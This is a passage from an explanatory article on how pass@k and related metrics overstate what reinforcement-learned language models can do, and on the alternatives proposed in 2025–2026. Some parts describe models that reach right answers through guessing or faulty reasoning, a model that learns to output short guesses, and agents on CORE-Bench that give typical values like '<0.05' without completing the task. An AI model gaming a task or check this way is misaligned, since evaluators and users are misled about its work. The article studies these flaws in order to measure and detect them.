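| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
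| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The loss is about 43 problems on Omni-MATH but only four on MATH-500, where the trained model was five problems ahead after 150 steps.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23, including all 19 that its RLVR version solved. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem for their AIME curves, and AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so listing every answer would solve every problem. Even 1,024 random guesses, with repeats allowed, would solve about 64% of the problems, or 19 of the 30. With this many samples, a few lucky answers could produce the base model's four-problem lead, even though the models were not guessing blindly.

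### The defence against the guessing objection

Yue and colleagues raised the guessing objection themselves. They do not cite *Keep Guessing?*, and their hand checks follow earlier ones by Brown and colleagues.

They first replied that the same crossover appears in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every unit test. They listed the problems each model solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The models before and after RLVR solved 19 of the same problems. Only the earlier model solved another four, and only the RLVR model solved another one. This is better evidence than the AIME result, although the difference is again a few problems.

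Their second reply was to read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For AIME, they first tried to remove guessable problems. They asked the 7B base model for answers without reasoning and dropped the problems it got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30. The table shows how many hard problems had at least one valid chain.

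| Benchmark | Base model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics problems | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model's AIME figure leaves out a seventh problem, on which skipped steps made the reasoning hard to judge.

These checks show that base models can sometimes reason their way to rare answers. They are a weak test of how much luck contributes, because a problem passes if even one chain is valid, however many are invalid. A problem with a 4% success rate has about 41 correct answers in 1,024 samples. If only one correct answer in ten came from valid reasoning, the chance of finding at least one valid chain among the 41 would still be about 99%. Yue and colleagues also did not report whether they found valid chains for the four AIME problems that only the base model solved.

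Judging validity is difficult too. Yue and colleagues printed as correct a chain that solves an AIME problem about how many of 900 residents own all four items. After two failed approaches, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. Because the model subtracts one total from the other, the two errors of 100 cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. The final method is sound, so the answer was not a guess, but a strict reader would reject the chain.

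### Counting only valid reasoning

In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues responded to Yue and colleagues by proposing a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They do not cite *Keep Guessing?* either. CoT-Pass@K uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. If ten of 1,000 samples have the right answer but only one of those ten has valid reasoning, ordinary pass@100 is about 0.65, while CoT-Pass@100 is 0.1.

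They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model built from it. Reading every chain by hand would have taken too long, so they used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each chain three times. They reported results for chains that passed at least one check, a majority of checks, or all three.

The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every budget up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, because the base model soon found valid solutions. The RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues suggested this was because it had trained only on mathematics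 problems with whole-number answers.

Some of the base model's flawed solutions reach correct answers that would be hard to guess. One AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point on the hyperbola, but its equation gave the right answer, 480. On a tetrahedron problem, the model wrote faulty formulas, then said it had reached 104, the correct answer, "after calculating the values", but showed no calculation. It may have memorized the answer, since AIME 2024 was already public. Checking answers against a list of common ones would not detect either case.

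Wen and colleagues also argued that rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while invalid ones do so 10% of the time. The average success rate is then 26%. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares each chain's reward with the average for its group, so on average it reinforces valid chains and discourages invalid ones. Wen and colleagues proved that this holds whenever valid chains are more likely than invalid ones to reach the right answer and the groups are large enough.

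Individual lucky answers still earn a reward, however. In this example, 69% of the rewarded attempts have valid reasoning. If only 1% of the model's attempts had valid reasoning, that share would fall to about 8%, and training would mostly reinforce flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained a model. After 180 steps, it got nearly every easy training question right, but the judge still found faulty reasoning in a substantial fraction of its responses.

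These results depend on the judge, which Wen and colleagues called a key limitation. They checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, though its three verdicts on a chain sometimes conflicted. Requiring all three to agree removes occasional mistakes but not ones the judge makes every time. They also instructed the judge to look for missing steps and incomplete explanations, so CoT-Pass@K may favour RLVR models partly because those models write out their reasoning more fully.

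### Requiring repeated success

In *Beyond Pass@k* (October 2025), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by measuring Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. With τ = 0.2, for example, a problem counts only if at least 20% of the attempts are correct.

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%. Cover@0.2 is 100% for A and 50% for B, but Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and still 50% for B.

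Dragoi and colleagues proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, every value of τ has the same weight. As k grows, the weight shifts to values of τ near zero, and at k = 1,000 more than 99.99% of it is on values below 0.01. Coverage with a thousand attempts therefore gives almost no information about how reliably a model solves a problem.

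They tested this on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values in the test set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model before RLVR, reached full coverage with 8,192 attempts. Guessing each of the 30 values once would have done the same in 30 attempts, and picking from them at random would have reached about 97% coverage after 100. Across five types of harder mathematics problem, this model had a Cover@0.2 of 14.9% but a Cover@0.8 of 1.1%. After training with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

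Cover@τ also discounts rare but valid solutions. If a model finds a sound solution to a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, it gets no credit at τ = 0.2, although that solution could be very valuable to someone who could recognise it. Conversely, a faulty shortcut that reliably gives the right answer gets full credit. Cover@τ is a good measure of what a user can expect from a few attempts, but it cannot show whether a model can ever solve a problem by reasoning.

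### A number or a whole schedule

Another approach is to ask for an answer that is harder to guess. Alam and Rastogi (2025) did this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* with a scheduling task. The model receives a list of activities with start and end times and has to choose as many as possible without any overlaps. Suppose the activities run as follows:

| Activity | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
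| 1 | 8:30 | 9:45 |
| 2 | 9:15 | 10:15 |
| 3 | 10:00 | 11:30 |
| 4 | 10:30 | 12:00 |
| 5 | 8:00 | 9:00 |

The best method is to repeatedly choose the earliest-ending activity that does not overlap with those already chosen. This gives activities 5, 2 and 4. The model must give both the number of activities, 3, and the list. Alam and Rastogi built every problem to have only one best schedule. No problem had more than 16 activities, so guessing every number from 1 to 16 would always find the right count, but with 16 activities there are 65,535 possible selections.

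They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR, rewarding only the number, and then drew 256 samples for each of 462 test problems.

| Result with 256 samples | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Right number at least once | about 1.00 | slightly lower |
| Right number by majority vote | about 0.24 | about 0.68 |
| Right schedule at least once | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Right schedule by majority vote | 0.004 | 0.34 |

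When only the number is checked, the model before RLVR seems to solve almost every problem, and training seems to narrow its range slightly. But the RLVR model solves more than four times as many problems as the earlier model when the schedule itself is checked. Some of this gap may come from formatting, because a response without a readable list counted as wrong. Even so, near-perfect coverage on the number was not evidence that the model could find the schedules.

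Rewarding only the number improved the schedules in this task, but it had a different effect in a second task, where the model had to find the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers without reordering them. After a few training updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. Its majority vote on the length improved, but it remained poor at giving the sequence itself. After training, Alam and Rastogi could predict much of the variation in its answers from simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rose. They could not do this before training. The model had apparently learned to make better guesses, as Yona and colleagues had feared.

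Rewarding the exact sequence worked better, and the majority vote found the right sequence for about 42% of problems, up from 8%. The experiments mainly used one 7B model and two tasks, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not how common each is.

### Reporting results in 2026

The simplest precaution is to leave out questions with few possible answers. Random guessing among four options finds the right one within eight attempts 90% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests, but later work has not always done so.

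Another option is to limit k, though a suitable limit depends on the benchmark. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported pass@k only up to 32 in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, and considered this enough to measure how widely a model explores. On AIME, 32 random picks per problem would solve only about 3% of problems, compared with 64% for 1,024. But on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark they also used, questions normally have four options, so 32 random picks would solve practically all of them.

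Guessing can also affect benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) rated records of these tasks for "guessing vulnerability", from 0 for no evidence to 3 for a flaw that affects whether the agent passes. They found clear cases in CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce the results of scientific papers. Some questions ask for the colour of a line or the label of an axis. Agents sometimes gave a typical value for a statistical result, such as "<0.05", without completing the task.

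Mohl and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find these flaws. Measured against human reviews of 79 records, GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the guessable cases and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 44% and wrongly flagged 6%.

Limiting k creates a different problem if researchers want to predict results for more attempts. Singh and Singh (2026) showed in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per problem generally cannot determine coverage at k larger than n, even with an unlimited number of problems. In 16 attempts, a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success looks almost the same as an impossible one. In 1,000 attempts, the model would have a 63% chance of solving the first problem at least once.

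They applied this to Brown and colleagues' samples. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, 16 attempts per problem are compatible with a failure rate at k = 1,000 from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600. The corresponding coverage ranges from about 92% to almost 100%. With 64 attempts, that range narrows to about 97%. Singh and Singh recommend making at least k attempts to report pass@k, and presenting any forecast beyond that separately, with the range the data allow.

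### Imperfect checkers and machine-checked proofs

Tasks whose answers are hard to guess still need a reliable checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* examined this for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, by running a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed the original ones. Weaker models produced more false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. If only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, drawing more samples will not make it as accurate as a model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

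Further attempts can even do harm. Problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be harder, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. When the analysis penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute needed to generate them. With a weak model and a large enough penalty, it was zero.

Machine-checked proofs largely avoid this problem. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so more attempts do not increase the risk of accepting an invalid one. Guessing from a list of common answers does not help, because each proof has to establish its own statement. A list of standard proof commands might settle some easy statements, but the resulting proofs would be valid. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.
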